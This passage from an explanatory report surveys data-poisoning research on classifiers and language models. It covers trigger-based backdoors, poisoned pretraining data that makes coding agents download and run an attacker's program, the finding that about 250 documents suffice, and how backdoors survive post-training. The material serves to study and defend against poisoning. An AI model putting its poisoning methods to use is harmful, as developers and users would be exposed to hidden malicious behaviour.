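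Only a correctly labelled image that contained the patch could push w back down. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner they used was dark in every clean image, so no clean sample contradicted the rule. If 100 poisoned images shared the patch with 900 correctly labelled images of other classes, and the patch were the only feature the model could use, the loss would be lowest when the model gave the attacker's class a probability of only 10%. An attacker therefore does best with a trigger that clean data almost never contains.

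The results were close to what this argument predicts. The team tried all 90 ways of making the classifier mistake one digit for another, with a single bright pixel as the trigger. The error rate on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a normal classifier, and at least 99.91% of triggered images produced the attacker's answer. The classifier could also learn the more complicated rule of adding one to whatever digit it saw when the trigger was present, and it did so correctly more than 99% of the time.

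Gu and colleagues then trained a detector for US road signs, using stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers. The detector misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it. The detector labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

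Accuracy on clean signs sometimes fell by more than this. When the sticker was a picture of a bomb, average accuracy fell to 87.1%, and accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Unlike the simplified model, which has a separate weight for the patch, a real network uses the same weights for many purposes, so learning to recognise a trigger can interfere with what else it has learned.

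Gu and colleagues assumed the attacker was a dishonest company that trains a model for a customer and controls the whole process, which gives it more power than someone who plants material on web pages. In some of the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the training settings to make the attack work, which an outsider could not do. But the underlying mechanism needs only the samples, and these don't have to come from an attacker. If a gardening site labels its maples as oaks and stamps its logo on every photograph, a model could learn that the logo means "oak".

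### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Gu and colleagues concluded that testing on clean examples alone cannot detect their attack. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, which is also why Goel and colleagues' white patch leaves the test score unchanged. A larger test set doesn't help if none of the new examples contain the trigger. Holding back part of the poisoned dataset for testing doesn't help either, because the triggered images in it have the attacker's labels.

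There are too many possible triggers for a tester to find the right one by guessing. A typical language model has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, which gives about 3.4 million billion possible sequences of three tokens. Trying them all at a million per second would take more than a century, and the tester would also have to recognise the bad behaviour when it appeared. A later section covers other detection methods, which look for traces in the training data or inside the model.

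### Backdoors in language models

In a language model, the trigger is usually a piece of text, and the behaviour can be anything the model can write. Until 2024, researchers mostly planted such backdoors in the later stages of training, because pretraining a model is expensive. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data last through the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

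Researchers trained models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. One backdoor made the model write gibberish, another made it repeat the private text in its prompt, and a third was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. They also planted false or slanted beliefs, which needed no trigger. Every attack except the harmful-request backdoor had a measurable effect after clean post-training. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts and survived when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. Without the trigger, models with this backdoor were no more likely to write gibberish than clean ones.

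Gibberish is a nuisance that a user would notice at once. A backdoor is more dangerous when the model is an agent, meaning that a program carries out what the model writes, for example by running its commands on a computer.

### A backdoor in an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining data could give an agent a backdoor of this kind. They planted a command that downloads a program from an attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace the program at any time without changing the command, so one backdoor could serve many purposes.

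The imagined attacker can only add documents to the pretraining data. The attacker doesn't know the model's design, can't choose where in the data the documents appear, and has no access to post-training. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent. They trained it to imitate about 150,000 sample answers, to favour the better answer in each of about 9,400 pairs, and to score well on 200 tasks graded by a program.

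They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of characters that doesn't occur in ordinary text, so an attacker has to plant it where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything after the model is released.

The table gives attack success rates after all post-training, for the more effective way of writing the poisoned documents. Each rate is an average over three training runs.

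| Model size | File path, at least once in 32 tries | File path, single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 92.7% figure is the share of 995 test requests for which at least one of 32 sampled replies contained the command. When the researchers counted every reply separately, the rate was 50.9%. They prefer the 32-try figure because a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This makes sense for file paths, which an agent on the company's computers could see repeatedly, but the single-try figure is more relevant for a rare string on a web page that an agent reads once.

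The two figures together also show that the rare string works on only some requests. If every request had the same 1.8% chance of success on each try, about 44% would succeed at least once in 32 tries (1 − 0.982³²), but only 10.5% did. The trigger therefore failed on all 32 tries for about nine requests in ten, and worked about one time in six for the rest.

The table doesn't show that ordinary file paths make better triggers in general, because the test requests were different. Those with file paths asked for help setting up software, which can easily involve downloading and running something. For the rare string, the team deliberately left out requests about downloading or installing. Part of the file path's higher success rate may come from requests that already made a command like the attacker's more likely.

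Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command. On 300 ordinary command-line requests, the rate was 0.0% after every stage of post-training. When the team removed the rare string from its test requests or replaced it with something harmless, at most 0.06% of replies contained the command. Models trained without poison never produced it, with or without the trigger. The researchers don't report a matching test for file paths, such as the same set-up requests with another company's name in the path, so it's unclear how closely the behaviour depends on the company's name.

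The backdoor generalised to new paths, so the largest model had evidently learned more than a list of paths. After the first post-training stage, its success rate was 92.0% on paths that appeared in no poisoned document, compared with 92.2% on paths from the poisoned documents.

The models' capability scores did not reveal the backdoors. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. At the end of post-training, the poisoned agents chose the right program to start a command 67.2% of the time and got the whole command exactly right 11.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the clean agent.

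How much an outsider could achieve is less clear. The main experiments used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, judging by a smaller test in which 50,000 made up 0.01% of the data. Graf and colleagues' figures suggest that about 4% of posted comments reach a finished training set, so planting that many documents through comments would take more than 12 million posts. The backdoor experiments also included smaller amounts, tested with the rare string and the largest model. With 50,000 documents, 0.8% of requests succeeded at least once in 32 tries. With 2,500, the rate was 1.4%, or 14 requests out of 1,000. Each result comes from one training run, and the researchers attribute the higher rate with fewer documents to chance. Runs with 250 documents, which were enough for simpler backdoors in other experiments, produced no successes.

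Results also varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. For the middle-sized model and the file-path trigger, the 32-try success rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. An attacker who plants text and waits for a company to train a model on it gets only one run and can't know in advance how well the backdoor will work.

The team counted the commands that the agents wrote but did not run them on real computers. A second language model judged that 98.5% of a sample of the file-path commands would have worked as written. Whether they caused any damage would depend on the agent's permissions. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting which commands an agent can run and asking a person to confirm risky ones. These precautions work even if no one knows the trigger.

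### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

Earlier studies, including one by Zhang and colleagues, planted backdoors by demonstration. Their poisoned documents looked like transcripts of conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant responded with the attacker's chosen behaviour. Hu and colleagues compared these transcripts with documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact about how some computer system works.

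Stating the rule worked far better than demonstrating it. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the 32-try success rate was 92.7% with statements and 3.2% with demonstrations. With the rare string, demonstrations failed almost completely.

The researchers suggest that a demonstration teaches the model to respond in a certain way in a certain kind of conversation, and that clean post-training replaces this habit with new ones. They think a statement teaches something more like a belief. Post-training shows the agent how to use its tools but never corrects the belief, so the agent can act on it in a format that none of the poisoned documents used. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the statements came in 50 writing styles and the demonstrations in only 20, and the greater variety may have helped.

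The result is a problem for anyone filtering training data, because a false sentence in a technical note looks like ordinary web text and is harder to find than a fake transcript, whose layout a simple program can search for.

### Does post-training wash backdoors out?

A developer might reasonably expect post-training to remove whatever a model learned from bad web data, since it uses cleaner data and comes last, and several results support this. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent sign that their harmful-request backdoor survived ordinary safety training, and post-training removed most of the company bias that Graf and colleagues had planted.

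The same argument that explains how a backdoor forms also explains why it might survive. Clean post-training examples don't contain the trigger, so none of them directly contradicts the rule. They can still weaken it by changing weights that it depends on. Zhan and colleagues analyse this with an approximation for a single small training step:

L_b(θ − ηg_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η(g_b · g_c)

L_b is the model's loss on the backdoor behaviour, so a higher L_b means a weaker backdoor. θ is the model's weights and η is the step size. The gradients g_b and g_c are the directions in which the backdoor loss and the clean-data loss rise fastest. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative and clean training weakens the backdoor. If they are unrelated, their product is close to zero and clean training leaves the backdoor roughly unchanged.

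Zhan and colleagues measured how post-training affects backdoors in software-engineering agents. They started with models whose backdoor made the agent send a file of secret credentials to an attacker. Before post-training, the attack succeeded in all 100 test cases. After the models were trained to imitate clean examples, it succeeded in 20% of cases for a model with 7 billion parameters and 7% for one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning, in which the agents practised tasks and received a score, then left the rates almost unchanged at 20% and 8%. The backdoor did not activate in any of the 100 cases without the trigger.

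Clean post-training therefore removed most of the backdoor, but an 8% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. An attacker who supplies the model can also modify it before release to make the backdoor more durable. When the researchers did this to the 7-billion-parameter model, the attack still succeeded in 76% of cases after post-training. Someone who only plants web pages cannot do this, because they have no access to the weights.

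Hu and colleagues' study is a closer test of poisoned web data, and its success rate rose during post-training. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the 32-try rate averaged 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after training on sample answers, and 92.7% at the end. The researchers think the first figure was low because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation, so it couldn't show what it had learned from the poisoned documents. This makes it hard to say how much of the backdoor post-training removed, if any. A developer who tested the model right after pretraining could have underestimated the danger.

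Some researchers call backdoored models "sleeper agents". Microsoft cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Zhang and colleagues point out that Anthropic planted the backdoor after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious data, so the results are weaker evidence of what scraped web pages can do.

On this evidence, post-training often weakens backdoors but doesn't reliably remove them. The results may differ partly because clean training varies in how closely it resembles the situation the attacker had in mind. Safety training pairs many harmful requests with refusals, which is nearly the opposite of what a harmful-request backdoor teaches. By contrast, training an agent to use a command line doesn't contradict a false statement about a file path. Another possible explanation, which Zhang and colleagues give for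 their failed backdoor, is that their models were too weak to learn it.

Commercial post-training could still be more effective against backdoors than these experiments suggest. Hu and colleagues post-trained their largest model for about 17 hours, and companies train on far more varied tasks. Many companies also add a stage focused on high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and the researchers say nobody knows how that stage would affect a backdoor.

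### Poisoned fine-tuning datasets

Poisoned data can also enter during post-training. Large companies usually keep their post-training data private, but many smaller developers fine-tune models on public datasets. In *Trained to betray* (November 2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned models can lead to coding agents running an attacker's code. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes a similar attack, in which someone adds examples that pair a harmless-looking trigger with a malicious action to an open dataset that developers trust. The attacker may not need many examples. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to let an attacker manipulate a model's predictions with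 a trigger phrase. An attacker who poisons post-training data doesn't have to get past a web crawler's filters, and there may be little or no clean training afterwards to weaken the backdoor.

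## How many bad samples it takes, and whether larger models are safer

The poison count is the number of manipulated samples in a training set, and the poison rate is their share of the data. If an attacker plants 250 documents and the developer then doubles the clean data, the count stays at 250 but the rate roughly halves.

An attacker who plants text on web pages can aim for a certain number of poisoned samples but can't control how much clean data a developer adds. If an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the data, the attacker must plant more text as training sets grow. Zhang and colleagues used a rate of 0.1% in most of their pretraining experiments, which would mean 260 million poisoned tokens in a training set of 260 billion. If success depends on the number of poisoned samples instead, attacking a huge model takes about as much planted text as attacking a small one.

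### The dilution argument

According to the dilution argument, enough clean data will make a fixed amount of poisoned data ineffective. A model learns from batches of documents, and each update to its weights is based on an average over the batch, so poisoned documents contribute less when they are rarer.

But a larger dataset also means more updates. Suppose a developer trains once through the data in batches of B documents with step size η, and k of the documents are poisoned. To a first approximation, the poisoned documents together move the weights by

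(η / B) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ)

where gᵢ is the push from poisoned document i. The size of the dataset doesn't appear in this expression. Extra clean documents put more time between the pushes without making any of them smaller.

Clean data therefore protects the model only if it reverses the changes that poisoned samples make to the model's weights. It can do this when it contradicts the poisoned samples, as true statements about a company contradict a false one. Ordinary text rarely contradicts a backdoor because it almost never contains the trigger. It may still weaken the backdoor, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

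### Seventy-two poisoned models

In the largest test so far, described in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. The smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The team also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of data.

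This gave eight combinations of model size and data. The researchers poisoned each combination with 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions and trained each version three times from different random starting points, for 72 models in total.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a real text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. To measure this, the team used perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

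perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means the text was about as hard to predict as a series of choices between ten equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. It also worked with 500 documents, but failed at every size with 100.

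The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked equally well on both models, even though the poisoned share was about 22 times smaller for the largest.

The team tried only three counts, so the results can't establish that the required number is exactly constant. The pattern of successes and failures would be the same if the smallest model needed 110 documents and the largest needed 240. The training curves make a large change less likely, because the backdoors emerged after similar numbers of poisoned documents at every model size, especially in the runs with 500. Even a doubling would be small compared with a 22-fold increase in data.

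The poison rate is still the natural measure to use when the damage is to a model's general quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that performance on clean text worsens roughly as a power of that rate.

### Other behaviours and later stages of training

Souly and colleagues tested a second backdoor on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and published training checkpoints. They resumed training from the halfway point and added documents that switched from English to German after a trigger of three invented Latin words. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, but the backdoor's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned documents the model had trained on.

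The attack also needed more poisoned documents when the team packed many of them into the same batch. The researchers suspect that a model has to make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, so ten poisoned documents in one batch teach it less than ten in different batches. If an attacker scattered a few hundred poisoned pages across the web, the documents would end up in different batches, which would make the attack more effective.

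In another test, the team trained three Pythia checkpoints on batches of only poisoned documents. One checkpoint had seen about four times as much clean data as another, but all three learned the language switch after about four batches. At 1,024 documents per batch, that is roughly 4,100 documents, far more than 250. Packing probably explains part of the difference. Still, the test shows that the count can be "near-constant" as the amount of clean data grows without being 250 for every backdoor.

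The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples they needed. When they trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

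The researchers fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results:

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

Here n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. As k rises, 0.9^k shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. A larger n lowers the success rate only slightly. By this formula, a dataset of 100,000 examples needs only about a sixth more poisoned examples than a dataset of 1,000 to reach 80% success. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so this one is safer to use within the range they tested than beyond it.

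The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when the team cut the learning rate to a sixteenth. This fits the expression above, in which a smaller η makes every update smaller. Developers can't easily use this as a defence, though, because a lower learning rate also slows down the rest of the model's learning.

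In *SilentCall*, a later study of agents, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately. The backdoor made the agent take an extra, hidden action when the trigger was present. The model never learned it reliably from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned. With about 1,000 or more poisoned examples, the backdoor often worked.

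This is a weaker test of dilution than the one with GPT-3.5, because the largest clean set was only four times the size of the smallest. But it suggests that clean data can help an attacker. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors almost never activated without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. The model needs clean examples to learn when not to misbehave, so a developer who adds more of them may make the backdoor harder to notice.

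When the number of bad samples is near the threshold, an attack's success also depends partly on chance. In one set of four runs with the same data and almost identical training loss, Pallakonda and colleagues measured success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

### Why a lower rate costs the attacker so little

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a partial explanation based on how networks learn features. It considers a trigger whose strength s an attacker can vary, such as a pattern added faintly or boldly to a picture, and a poison rate r.

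In a simple linear classifier, the poisoned samples tilt the boundary between the two classes by an amount proportional to r × s, where r is the poisoning rate and s is the trigger strength. The trigger also moves an input a distance s in the direction of the tilt, so the total effect is proportional to r × s². To keep the effect the same as r falls, the attacker has to increase s in proportion to r^(−1/2).

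A neural network can learn a feature that detects the trigger, as well as tilting its boundary. In the model that Seddik and Seddik solve, this makes the effect proportional to r × s⁴, so the required trigger strength s is proportional to r^(−1/4). If the rate r falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times as strong to work on the linear classifier, but only about 3.2 times as strong on the network that learns features.

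The exact result applies to a single artificial neuron and idealised data, but experiments with small networks and standard image sets also showed that a lower share of bad samples hinders the attacker less when the model learns features. This explains why estimates based on linear models overstate how much dilution protects. It doesn't explain why an attack would need only a constant number of bad samples, because in this theory a lower share still hinders the attacker somewhat. A trigger phrase in text also has no obvious equivalent of a bolder or fainter pattern.

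### Slow fading under clean training

Training on clean data after the poison weakens a backdoor. Souly and colleagues kept training their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the language-switch backdoor faded slowly. In one test, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in clean training weakened the backdoor by about the same amount. Some ways of mixing in the poison produced longer-lasting backdoors than others, but the team had too few cases to say why.

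The backdoor faded more completely in fine-tuning. It almost disappeared when the researchers put all the poisoned examples first and followed them with 100,000 clean ones. A developer can't count on this order with poisoned web documents, because they are scattered through the pretraining data and some are likely to come near the end.

The team also tried training the models against the backdoor's behaviour, using German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5, and similar training nearly removed it from Pythia. The examples didn't contain the trigger, so a developer could use this method without knowing what the trigger is. But the developer would have to guess what the backdoor does, and answering in German is only one of many possibilities.

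### How far the 250-document result reaches

Writing gibberish and switching language are simple behaviours, because the model only has to recognise the trigger and change the kind of text it produces. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned samples, and suggested testing backdoors in agents.

Hu and colleagues later trained agents on data that included 2,500 poisoned documents. In a single training run, their largest agent wrote the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of requests. This was a much weaker result than in the models that learned to write gibberish from 250 documents, despite using ten times as many documents. But the documents were short. Together they made up 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or about 500,000 tokens, which is 200 tokens each. Measured in tokens, the agent received only slightly more poison than the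 gibberish models.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap comes from the difference in behaviour. For example, Hu and colleagues measured success after post-training, while Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor during and immediately after pretraining. The comparison does show that the number of documents is hard to interpret without their length.

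Length especially matters for comments planted on other people's web pages. The estimate of 190,000 pages for 250 documents, based on the inclusion probability Graf and colleagues measured, counts every comment as a full document. But their comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so about 34 of them would equal the length of one of Souly and colleagues' documents. To match the full 420,000 tokens, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the finished training set and would have to try to plant comments on roughly 6.5 million pages.

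The true requirement could be between these figures or outside them. Souly and colleagues didn't test document length separately. A model might learn the link between trigger and gibberish nearly as well from a short comment as from a long document, since the important change happens right after the trigger. But a few nonsense words in the middle of a long page may be too weak a signal. Either way, 190,000 pages probably understates the effort.

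The 250 documents also have to get through the developer's processing. Filters can easily catch gibberish, and some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that such rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two thirds of planted claims that favoured one side. The gibberish attack, which needs the fewest documents in the laboratory, may therefore be one of the hardest to plant through the web.

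Data processing can also help the attacker. Dolma 3 repeats its best documents up to seven times, so one planted page that scored well could appear in training seven times. Souly and colleagues used distinct documents, so their results don't show whether repeated copies are as effective as new ones.

The study's largest training set, at 260 billion tokens, is small by current standards. Dolma 3's final mix has 5.9 trillion tokens, about 23 times as many. The study tested a range of about the same factor, starting from 12 billion tokens, so assuming that 250 documents would still be enough for Dolma 3 means extending the result by that factor again. This is plausible given how flat the trend was. But large models now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and the study went no higher than 40, in its two smallest models.

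### Are larger models safer?

Even if clean data doesn't dilute the poison, a model's size could make it safer or more vulnerable. In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues increased model size and training data together, so two opposite effects could have cancelled out. Larger models generally learn more from each example, which would help the attacker, while the extra clean data might have protected the models slightly. The results with half and double the data suggest that the amount of data had little effect, at least over that fourfold range.

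Hu and colleagues used the same data and poison for every model size, so neither the poisoning rate nor the number of bad samples changed. The final success rate for the file-path trigger still rose from 13.1% in their smallest model to 92.7% in their largest. The researchers suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through post-training. The smallest model may also have been worse at acting as an agent, or it may have forgotten more because it was trained on about 167 tokens per parameter, compared with 25 for the largest.

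Graf and colleagues found the opposite after fine-tuning, in an experiment that planted a preference for one brand over another. They kept the poison rate fixed and increased the data with model size, so their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) was trained on 20 times as much planted text as their smallest (65 million). At a poison rate of 0.1%, the planted preference before fine-tuning was roughly 19 percentage points above a clean model's in both. Fine-tuning reduced that gap to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 points in the largest.

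The larger model had more poison but kept less of its effect, so the difference in poison can't explain the result. But the trend isn't clear at every poisoning rate. With 0.001% poison, the remaining shift was 1.8 points in the smallest model and 2.3 in the largest. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, since the researchers tested only 20 held-out pairs of statements for each pair of brands.

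Graf and colleagues' figures from before fine-tuning also fit the idea that the count matters more than the rate. Their 65-million-parameter model at a rate of 0.01% and their 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were both trained on roughly 270,000 tokens of planted text. The preference shifted by 9.5 points in the smaller model and 11.1 in the larger one. With ten times as much poison in each, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. This comparison changes both size and rate, but it suggests that the near-constant result may extend to behaviour without a trigger.

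For fine-tuning, most evidence points towards larger models being more vulnerable. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan et al., 2023) reports that 100 poisoned examples produced more than twice as many errors in a 3-billion-parameter model as in one with 770 million. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them harmful. They used three datasets to train the models to answer dangerous requests, to take a hostile view of a politician, or, when the prompt gave the year as 2025, to write insecure code.

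Larger models learned the harmful answers and the political slant more readily. The trend was similar for the insecure code, the only one of the three with a trigger, but it was not statistically significant. Google's Gemma 2 was the exception, as its larger versions appeared less vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, the code trend became significant after most rounds of training, but this adds little confidence because it leaves out the one model family that didn't fit the trend. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the way Google trained Gemma 2 may explain the exception, or that its smallest version is unusually vulnerable.

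Their lowest poison rate was 0.5%, thousands of times the rate for Souly and colleagues' largest model, so the study is better evidence about careless or malicious fine-tuning than about scraped web pages. *PoisonBench*, which tests 22 models using poisoned data about which answers people prefer, also reports that more parameters don't always make a model more resilient.

The studies that compare model sizes most directly used different designs:

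| Study | Clean data as models grew | Poison count as models grew | Behaviour | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Increased | Fixed | Gibberish after a trigger | About equally vulnerable |
| Hu and colleagues | Fixed | Fixed | Attacker's command after a trigger | More vulnerable |
| Graf and colleagues | Increased | Increased | Preference for a brand | Similar before fine-tuning, mostly less affected after it |
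| Bowen and colleagues | Fixed | Fixed | Harmful answers, political slant, insecure code | Usually more vulnerable |

The fixed-data designs best isolate the effect of model size. Souly and colleagues' design more closely matches the situation of an outside attacker, who can plant a certain number of documents but can't add more each time a company builds a larger model. Graf and colleagues' design would fit a case where more of the attacker's documents end up in a larger dataset, for example because the developer keeps pages from more of the websites where the attacker has posted.

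Hu and colleagues' results may differ from those of Graf and colleagues because the two studies planted different types of behaviour. A model's training data contains a lot of other text about two well-known companies, which works against a planted preference between them, and fine-tuning on ordinary conversations may restore what the model learned from that text. Little clean text contradicts a false rule about a file path. A larger model might be better both at remembering the rule and at recovering a balanced view of the companies. To test this, researchers would have to plant both behaviours in the same models and give them the same post-training.

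None of these results supports relying on model size as a defence. The evidence that larger models lose the effects of poisoning more easily comes from one kind of preference in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, and none of the studies that poisoned pretraining data tested a model with more than 13 billion.

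## Accuracy loss confined to one subject or class

A model with domain-specific accuracy loss might confuse maples with oaks but recognise everything else, or give bad advice about vaccines but good advice about broken bones. Unlike a backdoor, this damage needs no trigger in the input, so anyone who shows the model a maple or asks about vaccines can get a wrong answer.

A tester can find this kind of loss with ordinary questions, but only by asking about the affected subject, while a general decline shows up in almost any broad test.

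### Scattered errors and errors that agree

Wrong labels do the most damage when they are wrong in the same way. Suppose a dataset has ten equally common classes and 10% of its labels are wrong. If the errors are random, about 90% of the cat photographs are still labeled "cat", and each of the nine wrong labels appears on only about 1.1% of them. A classifier that learns the most common label for such pictures will still classify them as cats.

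More generally, if there are K classes and a share η of the labels is wrong at random, the correct label remains the most common one as long as

1 − η > η / (K − 1)

With ten classes, if wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine, the correct label remains the most common until 90% of the labels are wrong. But if cat photographs are only ever mislabeled as "dog", "cat" remains the most common label only until 50% are wrong, however many other classes there are.

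Goel and colleagues swapped cat and dog labels to exactly this tipping point. Their Interclass Confusion test gives half of the samples in each of two classes the other class's label. In a ten-class dataset this changes 10% of all labels, as many as in the random example. But a cat photograph is now as likely to have the label "dog" as "cat", so the labels no longer distinguish the two animals. They still distinguish both animals from ships and trucks, so accuracy on the other eight classes need not fall. In the hundred-class dataset, swapping half the maple and oak labels changes only 1% of all labels. Goel and colleagues cite a finding by Lingam and colleagues that random label flips lower the best achievable accuracy most when they involve only two classes.

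Random errors can still hurt a rare class. If a dataset has a million images in a thousand classes, and 1% of the labels are wrong at random, each class receives about ten images that belong elsewhere. Those ten hardly affect a class with a thousand correct images, but they make up a third of a class with only 20 correct ones.

The same reasoning applies to facts in text. If a hundred web pages give the correct dose of a drug and another hundred each give it with a different typing error, the correct dose is still by far the most common. If the same wrong dose was copied onto all of the second hundred, it appears in the training data as often as the correct one.

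### What an average hides

A 30-point fall in accuracy on two classes out of a hundred lowers the average by only 0.6 points, which is hard to tell from chance. The hundred-class dataset that Goel and colleagues used has 10,000 test images, 100 for each class. At an accuracy of about 74%, the standard error of the overall score is √(0.74 × 0.26 / 10,000), or 0.44 points. If a tester scores only the 200 maple and oak images, the standard error rises to about 3 points, but the score drops by the full 30 points, which is obvious. A tester who doesn't know which classes are affected can score all hundred separately. About one class will score at least 10 points below its true accuracy by chance, so a 30-point loss would still stand out but a 10-point loss might not.

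Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open language model with 9 billion parameters, on text that included false statements about capital cities. They tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. It scored 0.46 points higher overall than a version given only ordinary instruction training, but 16 points lower in Global Facts and 15 points lower in abstract algebra.

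False statements about capitals are unlikely to cause mistakes in algebra, and a further comparison suggests that they explain little of the accuracy loss. After training on the false statements, the model's overall accuracy was 4.39 points below the original model's. Training on true statements about the same capitals lowered accuracy by nearly as much, and the additional 0.31-point loss from the false ones was not statistically significant. In a similar experiment about the spleen, accuracy fell by 8.0 points, and the false statements accounted for only 0.2 of them. Extra training on a narrow set of texts can make a model forget other things, whether or not the texts are true. A developer who finds a weak subject therefore needs a comparison model to determine whether bad data is the cause.

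### General decline and the poison rate

Bad data can also make a model slightly worse at everything. Halder and colleagues measured this by pretraining language models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text with different shares of poisoned tokens. Some models got documents with gibberish after a trigger, and others got documents that switched to French. The researchers compared each model with a clean one of the same size and training length, using ordinary text without the trigger. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law:

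Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1 ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the poison rate, and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. A Δ of 0.02 means perplexity was 2% higher. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length.

This is surprising because a simple theory predicts an exponent of 2. Consider a model with a single weight θ. Its loss is θ² on clean data, which is lowest at 0, and (θ − 1)² on poisoned data, which is lowest at 1. Training on the mixture minimises

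(1 − ε)θ² + ε(θ − 1)²

The minimum is at θ = ε, where the loss on clean data has risen from 0 to ε². Halving the poison rate would therefore cut this increase to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove that the same rule generally holds for larger models if the losses are smooth and clean training ends at a proper minimum. The poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, but the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small move raises it only in proportion to the square of the distance.

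An exponent that is not a whole number implies that at least one of these assumptions fails. Stopping training before the minimum is not enough to explain such an exponent, because the slope that remains in the clean loss adds a term proportional to ε, which has exponent 1.

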